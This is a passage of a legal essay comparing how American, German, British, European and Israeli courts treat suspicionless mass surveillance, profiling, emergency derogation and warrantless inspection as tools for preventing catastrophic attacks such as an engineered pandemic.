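Germany's highest court once accepted a version of Posner's argument. In 2008 it struck down two states' laws on police license plate readers (German Federal Constitutional Court, *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void*, 2008). But it also said that police do not interfere with a driver's rights if the plate matches nothing and the system deletes it immediately.

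A man with homes in Bavaria and Austria then challenged Bavaria's number plate readers. Germany's top administrative court ruled that the readers could not affect his rights because his plate was on no police list. The German Federal Constitutional Court disagreed in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), voting five to two on this point and abandoning its earlier view.

They kept an exception for data that a system picks up only for technical reasons and deletes without a trace, when the authorities have no interest in it. Plate readers do not qualify, because police can find a wanted car only by checking all the others. The police therefore take a specific interest in every driver, and reading the other plates is a necessary and intended part of the check. Automation enables police to check so many people, so it does not make the check harmless.

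The court also rejected the argument that drivers suffer no harm if the system lets them pass, because they may continue only if the police have nothing against them. The judges wrote that people in a free society can generally move around without the state arbitrarily recording their movements and without having to prove that they are law-abiding.

A government might reply that its cameras are more like speed cameras, which the court treated differently. A speed camera monitors driving without recording plates, and takes an identifying photograph only after it detects a violation. Software would work similarly if it analyzed body movements in blurred footage and saved an image only when it detected something dangerous. This is the best design for a preventive regime in Germany, but it might not be enough. The court noted that speed cameras target a risky activity, and that people who take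 part in it have a special responsibility toward the public. Walking through a town would not count as such an activity, though handling pathogens in a laboratory could.

Although the court found an interference, it did not hold all plate readers unlawful. The interference was less serious because, among other things, plates are public, the check takes seconds and the system does not target faces. The secrecy of the checks and the number of innocent drivers made it more serious. Overall, the court judged the interference to be of "considerable weight", so police need specific, reviewable grounds and must be protecting something important, such as human life. They may check plates over a larger area when the danger is more serious and urgent, but the area must have limits. Speculative checks at any time and in any place are incompatible with the rule of law.

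Other European courts also count the scan, though they weigh it differently. The British judges in Bridges counted it even for faces that the system deleted almost instantly. The European Court of Human Rights counts bulk interception from its first stage, and the EU Court of Justice counts automated analysis of phone and internet records.

### A million people, ten alerts

Suppose cameras in a city's streets scan a million people in a day. The software flags ten and immediately deletes its data on the other 999,990. Officers watch the ten clips and find one real plotter. The courts and scholars would count the people affected very differently:

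| Approach | People whose rights the scan affects | What the state has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband-only rule, if the software qualified | None | Any later search or arrest of the ten |
| Kerr's exposure test | Up to 10 | Showing officers the ten clips, if what they reveal is private |
| The Fifth Circuit's view of databases, if it extended to cameras | 1 million | The whole scan, which no warrant could authorize |
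| German Constitutional Court, if the software checked identities | 1 million | The whole scan, on specific grounds |
| British and Strasbourg courts | 1 million, nearly all of them slightly | The whole scan, under a law with adequate safeguards |

The German total is even higher if one counts interferences instead of people. The court treats recording a plate and checking it as two interferences, and any later use of a match as another. A face recognition system built the same way would produce two million interferences before an officer watched any footage.

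In the United States, a case could depend on whether a million scans that no human sees count as a million searches or none. Even if none did, police would need grounds to act on the alerts. If one in ten people flagged were a real plotter, police could probably justify stopping each person briefly for questioning, which requires only reasonable suspicion. Those odds are less certain to give them probable cause to search ten homes.

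In Europe, a scan that counts as an interference may still be lawful. The British judges in Bridges refused to multiply the negligible effect on each passerby by the number of people scanned, while the German judges held that checking so many innocent people made the interference more serious. A government that scanned a million people to catch one plotter would therefore have a much better chance of defending the scan in a British court than in a German one.

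## May the state search everyone, without suspicion, to prevent an attack?

If an American court held that scanning a city's population was a search, the government would normally need a warrant, which it could not get. The Fourth Amendment's requirements of probable cause and particularity were meant to rule out general warrants, which British officials had used in the eighteenth century. These warrants named no suspect or particular place, so the officers decided whose home to enter.

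Under universal surveillance, officials would still choose what the software looks for and which alerts to pursue, and they would lack probable cause against nearly everyone they searched. A government could reply that recording everyone avoids the worst feature of general warrants, which let an officer pick on a political opponent. That is a fair point about recording, but officials could still single people out through those choices.

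The government would therefore need an exception to the warrant rule. The most promising one is the special needs doctrine, which allows some searches without a warrant or individual suspicion if their main purpose is not ordinary crime control.

### How judges assess a checkpoint

American courts ask four questions about such a program:

1. What is it mainly for? If police mainly want evidence of ordinary crimes, the exception does not apply.
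2. How serious is the danger it addresses?
3. How much does it intrude on the people it searches?
4. Does it work well enough? It has to help, but it need not be the best method available.

In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), the Supreme Court let police stop every driver at a checkpoint and look for signs of drunkenness, because drunk driving was a grave danger and each stop was short. Police arrested only a tiny share of the drivers they stopped, but the Court considered the checkpoints effective enough and let officials choose among reasonable methods.

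In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), police used similar roadblocks to look for drugs. Although each stop was brief, the Court struck the roadblocks down because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. It added that police could almost certainly set up a suitably tailored roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack.

A worthy long-term goal does not justify a search program that works by gathering evidence for law enforcement. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and gave positive results to the police. The hospital wanted to push the women into treatment, but the Court rejected the special needs defense because the hospital pursued that goal by producing evidence for law enforcement.

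*MacWade v. Kelly* (2006) is the closest precedent for a preventive regime. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed New York police to search passengers' bags at subway stations to prevent bombings, without having to show that anybody was planning to attack the subway. But the searches were brief, and passengers who objected could leave the station.

### The best case for a preventive regime

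A government could argue that preventing mass death is the clearest special need. Prosecuting an attacker cannot undo a pandemic, and police may have had no grounds to suspect the attacker beforehand. If the risk of a bomb on a train justifies searching passengers without suspicion, the risk of a weapon that could kill millions should justify at least as much.

The government could also argue that its cameras intrude less than a checkpoint does, because nobody has to stop and face an officer and the software deletes nearly everything.

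This argument works well for a sensor at a station entrance that responds only to a dangerous pathogen, but it is much weaker for a system that tracks people for the rest of their lives.

### From a station entrance to a whole life

A preventive surveillance regime might not be unconstitutional merely because it is permanent. The Second Circuit accepted subway bag searches even though the danger of a bombing had no obvious end date. But unlike a bag search, a preventive regime would record where people go next, and the Supreme Court objected to that kind of record in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

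Homes are a bigger obstacle. The cases above concerned roads, stations and a hospital, and none suggests that police may search everyone's home. If a government excluded homes, the system would probably miss much of what it was built to find, because someone growing a pathogen would likely do it indoors.

People also could not decline. A subway passenger who dislikes the search can take a bus, but a driver already in line at a sobriety checkpoint has little choice. The chance to refuse therefore seems to make a search less intrusive without being strictly required. Allowing refusal also lets a bomber walk away and try another entrance. Police may accept that risk if random searches make an attack at a fixed time and place harder to plan. They could accept it less easily if the attacker could release a pathogen anywhere.

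Arrests and prosecutions would not automatically make the program unlawful, because the checkpoints upheld in *Sitz* also led to arrests. But if police regularly used the footage to catch burglars and drug dealers, a court could conclude that crime control had become the program's main purpose. To prevent that, the government could ban any use of the results except against weapons of mass destruction, but few legislatures would keep that rule for long.

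Finally, officials in Michigan could point to the drunk drivers they had caught. A preventive regime might catch nobody, and judges could not then tell whether nobody was planning an attack or the software was missing the people who were.

Courts would probably allow temporary screening around a credible threat, and they might allow permanent pathogen sensors in busy stations. Permanent surveillance of the whole population would go far beyond anything they have accepted as a special need. American courts also let officials inspect some regulated businesses without suspicion, but that rule does not cover the general public.

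### Threats at home and abroad

A government might defend its cameras as a national security measure instead of comparing them to checkpoints. The Supreme Court limited that argument in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), usually called *Keith* after the trial judge. It held that the government needs a warrant for electronic surveillance against domestic security threats, but did not decide what it needs for foreign powers and their agents. The government therefore needs a warrant to wiretap a resident who acts alone and has no foreign connections, who is the person a preventive regime most needs to find.

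The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires the government to show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). Section 702, added in 2008, removed the need for individual orders when agencies target foreigners abroad. The court instead approves the agencies' general procedures for up to a year at a time.

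Even this program does not screen everyone. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. Agencies obtain information about Americans only when a target is communicating with or about them, according to a fact sheet from the House Intelligence Committee Democrats. A government looking for an unknown attacker could not start this way, because it would not know whom to target.

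The main dispute is over what the FBI may do with Americans' messages once an agency has collected them. The bureau's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. A federal district judge ruled in *United States v. Hasbajrami* in February 2025 that the Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement applies to such searches. This was the first such ruling by any court, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The case was on appeal to the Second Circuit in March 2026.

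*Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes the opposite view, arguing that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI can get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. If that is right, a state that had lawfully recorded everyone could search the recordings whenever it liked. The argument is harder to defend after *Chatrie*, in which the majority worried about the government's power to look up anybody's past movements. But a company held the data in that case, so the government could still argue that the ruling doesn't cover data it holds itself.

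Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. Collection continues under an existing court order until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). By early December, Congress had not restored the law. Its supporters hoped to add it to the annual defense bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*), while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics wanted a warrant requirement first. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

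### Germany's search for "sleepers"

After September 11, 2001, Germany screened its population in a way that went well beyond a checkpoint. Some of the hijackers had lived there, so police looked for other "sleepers," terrorists who live quietly and obey the law until they are ready to attack. The police used electronic profiling (*Rasterfahndung*), which searches large databases for people who match a list of characteristics. The list described Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and came from certain countries with mostly Muslim populations.

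According to the Federal Constitutional Court (2006), universities, residents' registration offices and the national register of foreigners handed over about 5.2 million records in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, of which 11,004, or about one in 475, fit the profile. Nationwide, the states sent 31,988 records to the Federal Criminal Police Office, which compared them with other files, including lists of pilots and of people who needed security clearance for nuclear work. By the time of the ruling, the search had not uncovered any sleepers or led to any charges.

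Profiling has worked at least once. According to the German text of the order (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2006), it led police in the late 1970s to a hideout of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, where they arrested one of its members. But once the public learned of the method, the terrorists adapted.

The 2001 search was also crude. The office counted a match if two details agreed, such as name and country of birth, so it could easily confuse people who shared a common name. Modern software would make fewer of these mistakes, but it would not solve the basic problem that investigators had no reliable description of a sleeper.

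### Why a general threat was not enough

A Moroccan student at Duisburg University challenged the search. A local court had approved it under a state law that required a "present danger". The judge accepted that nobody could predict an imminent attack with certainty, but reasoned that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it had to be. The judge also noted that police knew of 42 suspected supporters or contacts of Osama bin Laden's network who lived or had lived in the state.

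A government defending a preventive regime would make the same argument about probability. Few harms are greater than the destruction of civilization, so by this reasoning even a remote chance of it might justify screening everyone.

The Constitutional Court agreed that the state can act on a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is greater and the intrusion is smaller. But it held that the mere possibility of an attack is not enough, and that officials must base their assessment of the probability on facts about the particular situation. The court therefore required a specific danger (*konkrete Gefahr*), meaning that harm to people's lives or to the security of the state is sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future. Neither the general threat of terrorism since 2001 nor international tension met this standard.

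The judges held this line for several reasons. Police normally act against people whose behavior attracts attention, but sleepers are inconspicuous by definition, so the search treated ordinary, lawful behavior as part of the profile. Nothing connected the millions of people in the databases with an attack, so the search would have no limit unless the danger had to be specific.

When police know of a specific danger, they also know what information they need. The state law let them request any data necessary for the individual case. Police who know of a plan to attack an airport can explain why they want a list of its employees, but if they are looking for terrorism in general, almost any fact about anybody might be useful.

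The court found a definite interference with the rights of the roughly 11,000 men whose records fit the profile, but it considered all 5.2 million people whose records were searched when it judged whether the search was excessive. It also objected that a search based on religion and origin could stigmatize Muslims.

Justice Haas dissented from the outcome, which the court decided six to two. Haas thought the intrusion was minor because the authorities already held the data. Haas also thought that a search is no worse for one person because it covers other people too. The British judges in *Bridges* later reasoned similarly. Haas further argued that security makes people freer, and that waiting for a present danger would make profiling useless.

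The majority had partly answered the last objection. It agreed that profiling is too slow to help much against an imminent attack, so the danger need not be immediate. It also accepted that a danger can be permanent if specific facts make it sufficiently likely that harm could occur at any time over a longer period. However, the state may not pursue absolute security, "which in practice could hardly be achieved anyway".

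### Palantir's software and the 2023 ruling

The court returned to the issue when police began using software to analyze their own files. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir, and ran it as hessenDATA. It links separate police databases and shows connections between people, places and events. By late 2022 a total of 2,099 people had access, and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of these, the aim was to prevent crimes as a precaution rather than to avert a particular danger. Hamburg had passed a law nearly identical to Hesse's but had never used it.

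In *Automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down laws that let police use data-analysis software as a precaution. It held that the analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the software processes. Because the laws put almost no limit on the data or the methods, the court ruled that police could use the software only if there was at least an "identifiable danger" (*konkretisierte Gefahr*) to something as important as human life.

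This lets police act somewhat earlier than a specific danger does. They need not know how events will unfold, but they need facts showing what kind of attack may occur and that it will happen within a foreseeable time. They must also know enough about the people involved to aim the surveillance mostly at them. A preventive regime could hardly meet that last condition, because it screens everyone to find out who those people are. The state would therefore probably have to show a specific danger instead. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2020) had already required at least an identifiable danger before the authorities could use data mining in their joint counterterrorism database to avert an attack.

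Parliament may allow analysis before any identifiable danger exists, but only if it strictly limits the data and the methods and explicitly excludes self-learning systems. It may not let police search large amounts of personal data for unknown suspicious patterns unless they have specific grounds or the law restricts how they search. The court considered it particularly serious for software to rate how dangerous a person is, and much less serious for software to identify dangerous places without producing information about individuals.

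The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) let police in Hesse keep using the software for a few months under interim rules. Police needed facts suggesting that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would follow. Those rules could help police stop the second attack in a series, but they would be little use against the first, which a regime meant to prevent the end of civilization has to stop.

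### New powers in Germany

German politicians still want such software. In 2026 the federal government proposed a package of security bills. One, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse*, would amend the law on the Federal Criminal Police Office to let the office use automated data analysis and biometric matching against publicly accessible internet material to combat international terrorism. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* would add the same two powers to criminal procedure.

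Experts at a parliamentary hearing in September considered the bills unconstitutional, Köver reports in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (2026). Civil rights groups also argue that the biometric matching violates the EU AI Act, according to heise online's *Digital dragnet search*. On October 20, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the data analysis powers as planned.

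A separate reform of the Federal Police Act has gone further. A parliamentary committee added sections on the automated detection of dangers and on real-time biometric detection (committee text, Bundestag). The amended bill went to a final vote on September 25 (Hausding, 2026, *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*). A voting mishap had delayed it in July, but this time the government had the majority it needed (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, 2026, *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*). It is unclear whether the law has taken effect. Live identification under it would also have to meet the conditions in Article 5 of the AI Act.

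Many German states are expanding police powers in similar ways. Jennissen (2026) warns in *KI für alle* that the new laws would let the police use AI to monitor public spaces and turn the internet into a police database. Ordinary legislation cannot lower the thresholds the Constitutional Court set in 2006 and 2023, so the court may well have to rule on these laws too.

### How specific must the threat be?

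American judges can accept a general threat as grounds for screening everyone if the search is brief, limited to certain places and not mainly for crime control. German judges look first at the facts about the threat itself, and they generally require better facts for a more intrusive search.

| What the government knows | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| One person might someday be able to kill millions | Enough for brief searches in places such as subway stations; probably not for permanent screening of everyone | Not enough to profile the population |
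| A cheap method for making a pandemic virus is public, and police have arrested two people who tried it | A stronger case for searches in busy places; no clear authority for screening everywhere | Possibly a permanent danger, if the facts make another attempt sufficiently likely |
| Someone plans to release the virus in a particular city this weekend | Roadblocks and searches around the city are almost certainly lawful | A specific danger, which can justify screening people nobody suspects |

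German and American law differ less on small intrusions. In its 2008 ruling on license plate readers, the Bundesverfassungsgericht rejected scanning that had no cause or covered whole areas, but said random spot checks might be allowed because they intrude less. The reasoning behind American checkpoints is similar.

For a system that covers everybody, the German rule is clearer than the American one and harder to weaken. An American court that considered machine scanning a trivial intrusion could decide that a general threat of mass death outweighs it, because the special needs doctrine sets no minimum for how likely an attack must be. A German court could not reach that result for large-scale profiling without abandoning the 2006 ruling. Even with the published virus, the German government would have to present facts suggesting that screening the population would help find the next person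 to try it.

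## Can an emergency suspend these protections?

A government that cannot justify preventive surveillance under ordinary law might declare an emergency. In Europe, it could then suspend part of the Convention, within limits that the Strasbourg court enforces. The US Constitution has no comparable procedure for suspending the Fourth Amendment, although police facing an urgent threat may sometimes search without a warrant.

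### Suspending the Convention

Article 15 lets a state depart from its obligations in wartime or in another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". Lawyers call this derogation. The state's measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires and be consistent with its other duties under international law. The state must also tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe what it has done and why. The main purpose of this notice is to make the derogation public, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023).

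No emergency can suspend the bans on torture, slavery and punishment without law. The right to life also remains, except for deaths that result from lawful acts of war. A state can derogate from the right to privacy in Article 8, but it would still have to show that the situation strictly required its surveillance.

A derogation affects only the Convention. It would not suspend Germany's Basic Law or the EU AI Act. The Act's rule for urgent cases merely gives police 24 hours to ask for approval.

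The emergency must be actual or imminent, and so exceptional that the restrictions the Convention normally allows are plainly inadequate. Judges usually defer to governments on this, but in 2021 the Court rejected Armenia's claim that demonstrations after an election had threatened the life of the nation.

### Britain after September 11

Britain was the only Convention state to derogate in 2001 because of the threat from al-Qaeda. Parliament let the government detain, without charge, foreigners whom it suspected of international terrorism but could not deport, in many cases because they might face torture at home. The government detained sixteen people, some for more than three years.

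In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted by eight votes to one that there was an emergency, but ruled that the detentions were disproportionate. When the detainees took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, the British government argued that the House of Lords had been wrong.

In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights agreed with the House of Lords on both points. Al-Qaeda had not yet attacked Britain when the government derogated, but the government had evidence of planned attacks and could reasonably fear one at any time. The judges wrote that a state need not "wait for disaster to strike" before acting.

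They nevertheless found that Britain had violated the right to liberty of nine of the eleven applicants. British citizens also posed a threat, but the law left them free. It therefore failed to deal with the danger properly and placed the whole burden of indefinite detention on foreigners.

A preventive regime that recorded everyone would avoid that objection. But the case shows that the Court can give a government a lot of room to decide that the country is in danger and still examine what the government does about it.

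### An emergency with no end date

The European Court of Human Rights has never required an emergency to be temporary. It accepted that the one in Northern Ireland lasted for many years, and in *A. and Others* it was satisfied that Parliament reviewed the detention powers annually. The Court's factsheet *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022) describes derogation as "temporary, limited and supervised", while its 2023 guide leaves out "temporary", but neither document binds the judges.

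Article 15 requires states to respect their other international duties, so opponents of a permanent derogation could turn to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. The committee that monitors the treaty has said that emergency measures must be exceptional and temporary. But a similar argument failed in 2001, when a man from Northern Ireland cited the committee's criticism of the emergency powers there and the Court did not accept that Britain had breached the treaty.

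A standing technological danger could therefore qualify, though probably not while it was only a prediction. A prediction would also fail the EU threat test. Once instructions for a pandemic virus were public and police had caught people following them, a court would very likely accept that an emergency existed. Even Lord Hoffmann, the one dissenter in the House of Lords, might have agreed, because such a virus could threaten Britain's "existence as a civil community", which he thought terrorism did not.

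The government would find it harder to show that the situation strictly required watching everyone. The Court asks whether ordinary laws would have been enough, whether there are safeguards against abuse, and whether the state keeps reviewing the need for its measures. It accepts that a state cannot provide every safeguard on the first day of a crisis, but it expects the safeguards to improve. After ten years, a government could no longer claim it had lacked time to set up independent oversight or try milder measures, such as tighter control of DNA synthesis.

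These limits may be weaker in practice than they look. *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, a study of how states have used Article 15, argues that states already misuse the article for long, entrenched emergencies.

### No time for a warrant

The US Constitution allows the government to suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, during a rebellion or invasion, but it has no such clause for searches. American law deals with urgent threats mainly through the exigent circumstances exception, which lets police act without a warrant when they have a pressing need and no time to get one. For example, they may enter a house to help someone being attacked or to follow a fleeing suspect.

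The Supreme Court has kept this exception for location data. In *Carpenter* it mentioned bomb threats, active shootings and child abductions, and in *Chatrie* it again left room for searches in emergencies. If police learned that a man carrying a deadly virus had just boarded a train, they could probably get his phone's location without waiting for a warrant. The police in *Chatrie* could not have claimed such urgency because, according to the Court, they applied for their warrant 25 days after the robbery.

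The emergency exception does not cover continuous monitoring, because it depends on a particular emergency and ends when that emergency does. In *Mincey v. Arizona* (1978), police searched an apartment for four days after a suspect had shot an officer there. The Supreme Court held that they could look for victims and for a killer who might still be inside, but needed a warrant for the rest of the search. A government that had been filming the whole country for a year would struggle to argue that it had no time to get a warrant.

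The roadblock that the Court described in *Edmond* would cover more people, but it also presupposes an imminent attack.

Emergency access is also useless if nobody holds the data. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. A government that wanted to look up everyone's movements in a crisis would have to make sure beforehand that someone was recording them.

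### Israel's phone tracking

By March 2020, Israel's domestic security service, Shin Bet, was using a database of phone records to trace people who might have caught COVID-19. For nearly two decades, phone companies had been sending Shin Bet data on who contacted whom and where their phones were. *The Collapsed Bridge Loan* (Cahane, 2021) recounts that most Israelis learned of the database, which officials call "the Tool", only when a newspaper exposed it that month.

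The Health Ministry sent Shin Bet the name, identity number and phone number of each new patient. The agency worked out where the patient had been over the previous 14 days and who had been close by for more than 15 minutes. The ministry then texted those people and told them to isolate at home. The tracking did not require people to consent or install an app.

The first searches, around March 8, had no legal basis. The government then issued emergency regulations and later relied on a clause in the Shin Bet statute that allows extra tasks for "essential national security interests".

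On April 26, 2020, in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister*, the Supreme Court of Israel accepted this clause as a basis for the first weeks of tracking, because the virus was a severe and imminent danger and parliament had not had time to legislate. But the judges held that urgency justified less as time passed, and that parliament would have to pass a temporary law for the tracking to continue beyond the end of April. The Court also required journalists' consent to the tracking, to protect their sources.

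One of the judges, Hanan Melcer, relied on the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act to prevent a catastrophe before they know how likely or how bad it is. Defenders of a preventive regime could use the same argument. But Melcer also wanted any new law to forbid using the data in criminal investigations.

Parliament passed the law in July 2020. It let the government authorize tracking for up to 21 days at a time, with approval from a parliamentary committee. According to Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021), the government renewed the authorization almost automatically and made too little effort to develop the civilian alternative the law called for.

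On March 1, 2021, the Supreme Court ruled again, voting six to one to leave the law in force but restrict its use, according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, from Israel's mission in Geneva. The government had ignored the growing number of human contact tracers and the arrival of vaccines. After the ruling, Shin Bet could track only patients who refused to cooperate with those tracers, and the government had to write clear criteria for any further use. Justice Isaac Amit wrote that Israel was "the only Western democracy" to have used its secret service against the virus, Michigan Public (2021) reported.

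The law expired that July, but in November the government revived the tracking for the Omicron variant under five-day emergency regulations. The Court upheld the regulations because they were short and narrow. The government then dropped the plan, apparently because it lacked the votes in parliament to pass a new law.

### Did it work?

At first the tracking looked very successful. Kabir (2020) reported in *Spy Agency's Phone Surveillance Detected a Third of Israel's Covid-19 Cases* that by May 10, 2020, the Health Ministry credited it with finding 4,089 cases, about a third of the total.

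Later audits were less favorable. By early August, Shin Bet had identified 499,577 contacts, of whom 17,719, or about 3.5 percent, tested positive. The rate was about 24 percent for contacts whom investigators found by questioning patients, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*. Shin Bet said its rate had since risen to 4.6 percent, and the Health Ministry calculated 7.3 percent after adjusting for relatives and duplicates.

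The comparison is somewhat unfair to Shin Bet. Most people who stand near a patient do not fall ill, so a negative test does not prove that the phone data were wrong. Interviews also identify many relatives, who are especially likely to be infected. *Evaluating the Efficiency of Contact Tracing Technologies* (Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz, 2020) reports that only about a fifth of the people who received a text had been tested.

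Their other figures are harder to explain away. Since the start of the pandemic, tracking alone and interviews alone had each found about 31 percent of patients. But between July and early September, tracking alone sent 486,622 people into quarantine, while interviews alone sent 226,027. Successful appeals suggested that 17 to 24 percent of the tracking orders were mistaken. The Supreme Court judges later cited an error rate of about 40 percent among messages that officials had examined. The Tool sometimes treated people on different floors of a building as close contacts.

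Tracking seems to have contributed less as Israel hired more investigators. By December 2020, tracking alone accounted for 7 percent of detections, Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported. Even together, tracking and human investigation had flagged only 48 percent of confirmed cases in advance by late January, according to the State Comptroller of Israel (2021).

Tracing a virus is also much easier than finding a would-be mass murderer. Shin Bet started from known patients and looked for people who had been near them, and a laboratory could check within days whether those people were infected. A preventive regime would have no known cases to start from and no way to test what someone intends to do.

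### Should the law bend?

Bostrom expects resistance to extreme measures to weaken after a catastrophe. In his example where nuclear weapons are easy to make, he thinks a government could probably find the political will to confiscate glass and batteries once "mushroom clouds had risen over a few cities". He also supposes that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the destruction of whole regions. He is probably right about both. But public support for a measure does not show that it is necessary, and frightened people are unlikely to judge that well.

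Richard Posner, the former judge who defended scanning by computers, argues in *Not a Suicide Pact* (2006) that constitutional rights should shrink as danger grows. In his view, judges know little about terrorism, so they should usually let officials decide how to weigh rights against safety. This argument is most persuasive when the possible harm is irreversible, as in a pandemic, because Parliament can later repeal a surveillance law that proves excessive. But officials also control most of the evidence about whether their methods work. In Israel, for example, it took an outside auditor to show how many people the Tool was sending home for each patient it found.

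In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner, Richard Posner's son, and Adrian Vermeule defend deference on different grounds. They argue that governments may decide badly in emergencies, but judges are unlikely to do better because they are slower and less well informed. They also doubt that emergency powers tend to become permanent. Israel's experience gives them some support, because the tracking law expired and politicians, not judges, ended the revival of tracking during the Omicron wave. But the government kept renewing the program after circumstances had changed, until the Court restricted it. *A. and Others* suggests a better division of labor. Governments know more about threats, but judges can recognize without secret intelligence that a law against terrorists fails to cover half of them.

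Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, would give governments strong emergency powers but make them steadily harder to keep. In "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), he proposes letting the executive act alone for only a week or two after a major attack. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months. Another two months would require 60 percent, the next two 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. Israel's three-week authorizations show why the rising threshold matters, since short deadlines do little to limit emergency powers if the same majority can renew those powers indefinitely.

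Ackerman's plan suits a temporary crisis. If the recipe for a pandemic virus were permanently available, just over a fifth of legislators could end the surveillance after six months, even though the danger had not changed. Ackerman could answer that a measure meant to last for decades is no longer an emergency measure, and that its supporters should have to amend the constitution.

David Cole, a civil liberties lawyer and law professor, replied to Ackerman in "The Priority of Morality" (2004). He objects that emergency measures outlast the emergencies that prompted them and usually fall on minorities and foreigners, so most legislators can vote for them with little effect on their own supporters. Even an 80 percent threshold offers little protection to a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. Britain's detention of foreigners fits this pattern, as does the American internment of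 people of Japanese descent during the Second World War. Governments also extend emergency powers to new targets. In a case listed on the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* page, France used emergency legislation passed in response to terrorism to impose home curfews on people suspected of violence around a climate summit.

Universal surveillance would not necessarily remove Cole's main worry. The cameras would record legislators along with everyone else, but the alerts might still single out particular groups, as the profile in Germany's search for sleepers did with Muslim men.

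Bostrom writes that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be running before anyone invents the weapon, a problem that none of these proposals solves. In those scenarios, emergency powers would come too late unless the state had already built the system in normal times. Israel could trace its first patients within days only because Shin Bet had been collecting everyone's phone data for years, under an ordinary statute and without most people knowing.

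## What kinds of preventive monitoring do the rules allow?

Governments already watch for signs of catastrophic attacks in ways that courts accept. Inspectors visit laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, shops report suspicious chemical purchases, and cities test sewage for viruses. Each practice is lawful for a different reason, and that reason determines how far a government could expand it.

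### Inspecting dangerous businesses

American officials may inspect some businesses without a warrant or any suspicion. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Joseph Burger dismantled cars for parts in a Brooklyn junkyard. In November 1982, five police officers came to inspect it under a state law on such businesses and asked for his license and vehicle records, but he had neither. The officers checked serial numbers against a police computer and found that some of the cars were stolen.

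The Court upheld the inspection. It reasoned that owners in a "closely regulated" industry can expect less privacy, because they chose a business that they knew the state supervised. An inspection program must still meet three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. The regulation would not work if inspectors needed warrants, for instance because owners would have time to hide things.
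3. The law does the job of a warrant. It tells owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and it limits when, where and how widely inspectors may search.

The inspectors can be police officers, and they may arrest people for other crimes they discover. The rule is therefore more permissive than the special needs doctrine, under which close ties to law enforcement can invalidate a program.

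In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court kept the exception narrow. Los Angeles made hotels record their guests' names, addresses and license plates, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. The city argued that hotels were a closely regulated industry, but the Court disagreed and struck down the duty to show the records on demand by five votes to four. It had recognized only four such industries (liquor, guns, mining and junkyards), and hotels are not inherently dangerous.

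The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the records, and the Court left that duty in place. Police can still get the records with an administrative subpoena, a simple form that an officer can issue without probable cause, as long as the owner can contest it before facing a penalty. A legislature could probably use the same arrangement for businesses that sell laboratory equipment.

A laboratory that grows anthrax bacteria is a much better candidate for warrantless inspection than a hotel. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether an industry must be dangerous to count as closely regulated, but such a laboratory would qualify either way. It would not matter much if the industry were new, because in *Burger* the Court repeated an earlier warning that always requiring warrants to inspect new industries, such as nuclear power, would be absurd.

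The American rules on "select agents", a list of several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins, require extensive monitoring. Laboratories must register before holding a listed agent. The FBI checks everyone who will have access to it against criminal and terrorism records. The laboratory must log who enters and what it has in stock, and report any loss. Federal inspectors may arrive without notice. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also keep assessing whether its staff remain trustworthy. These rules resemble a small-scale preventive regime, but they cover only people who asked to work with the agents.

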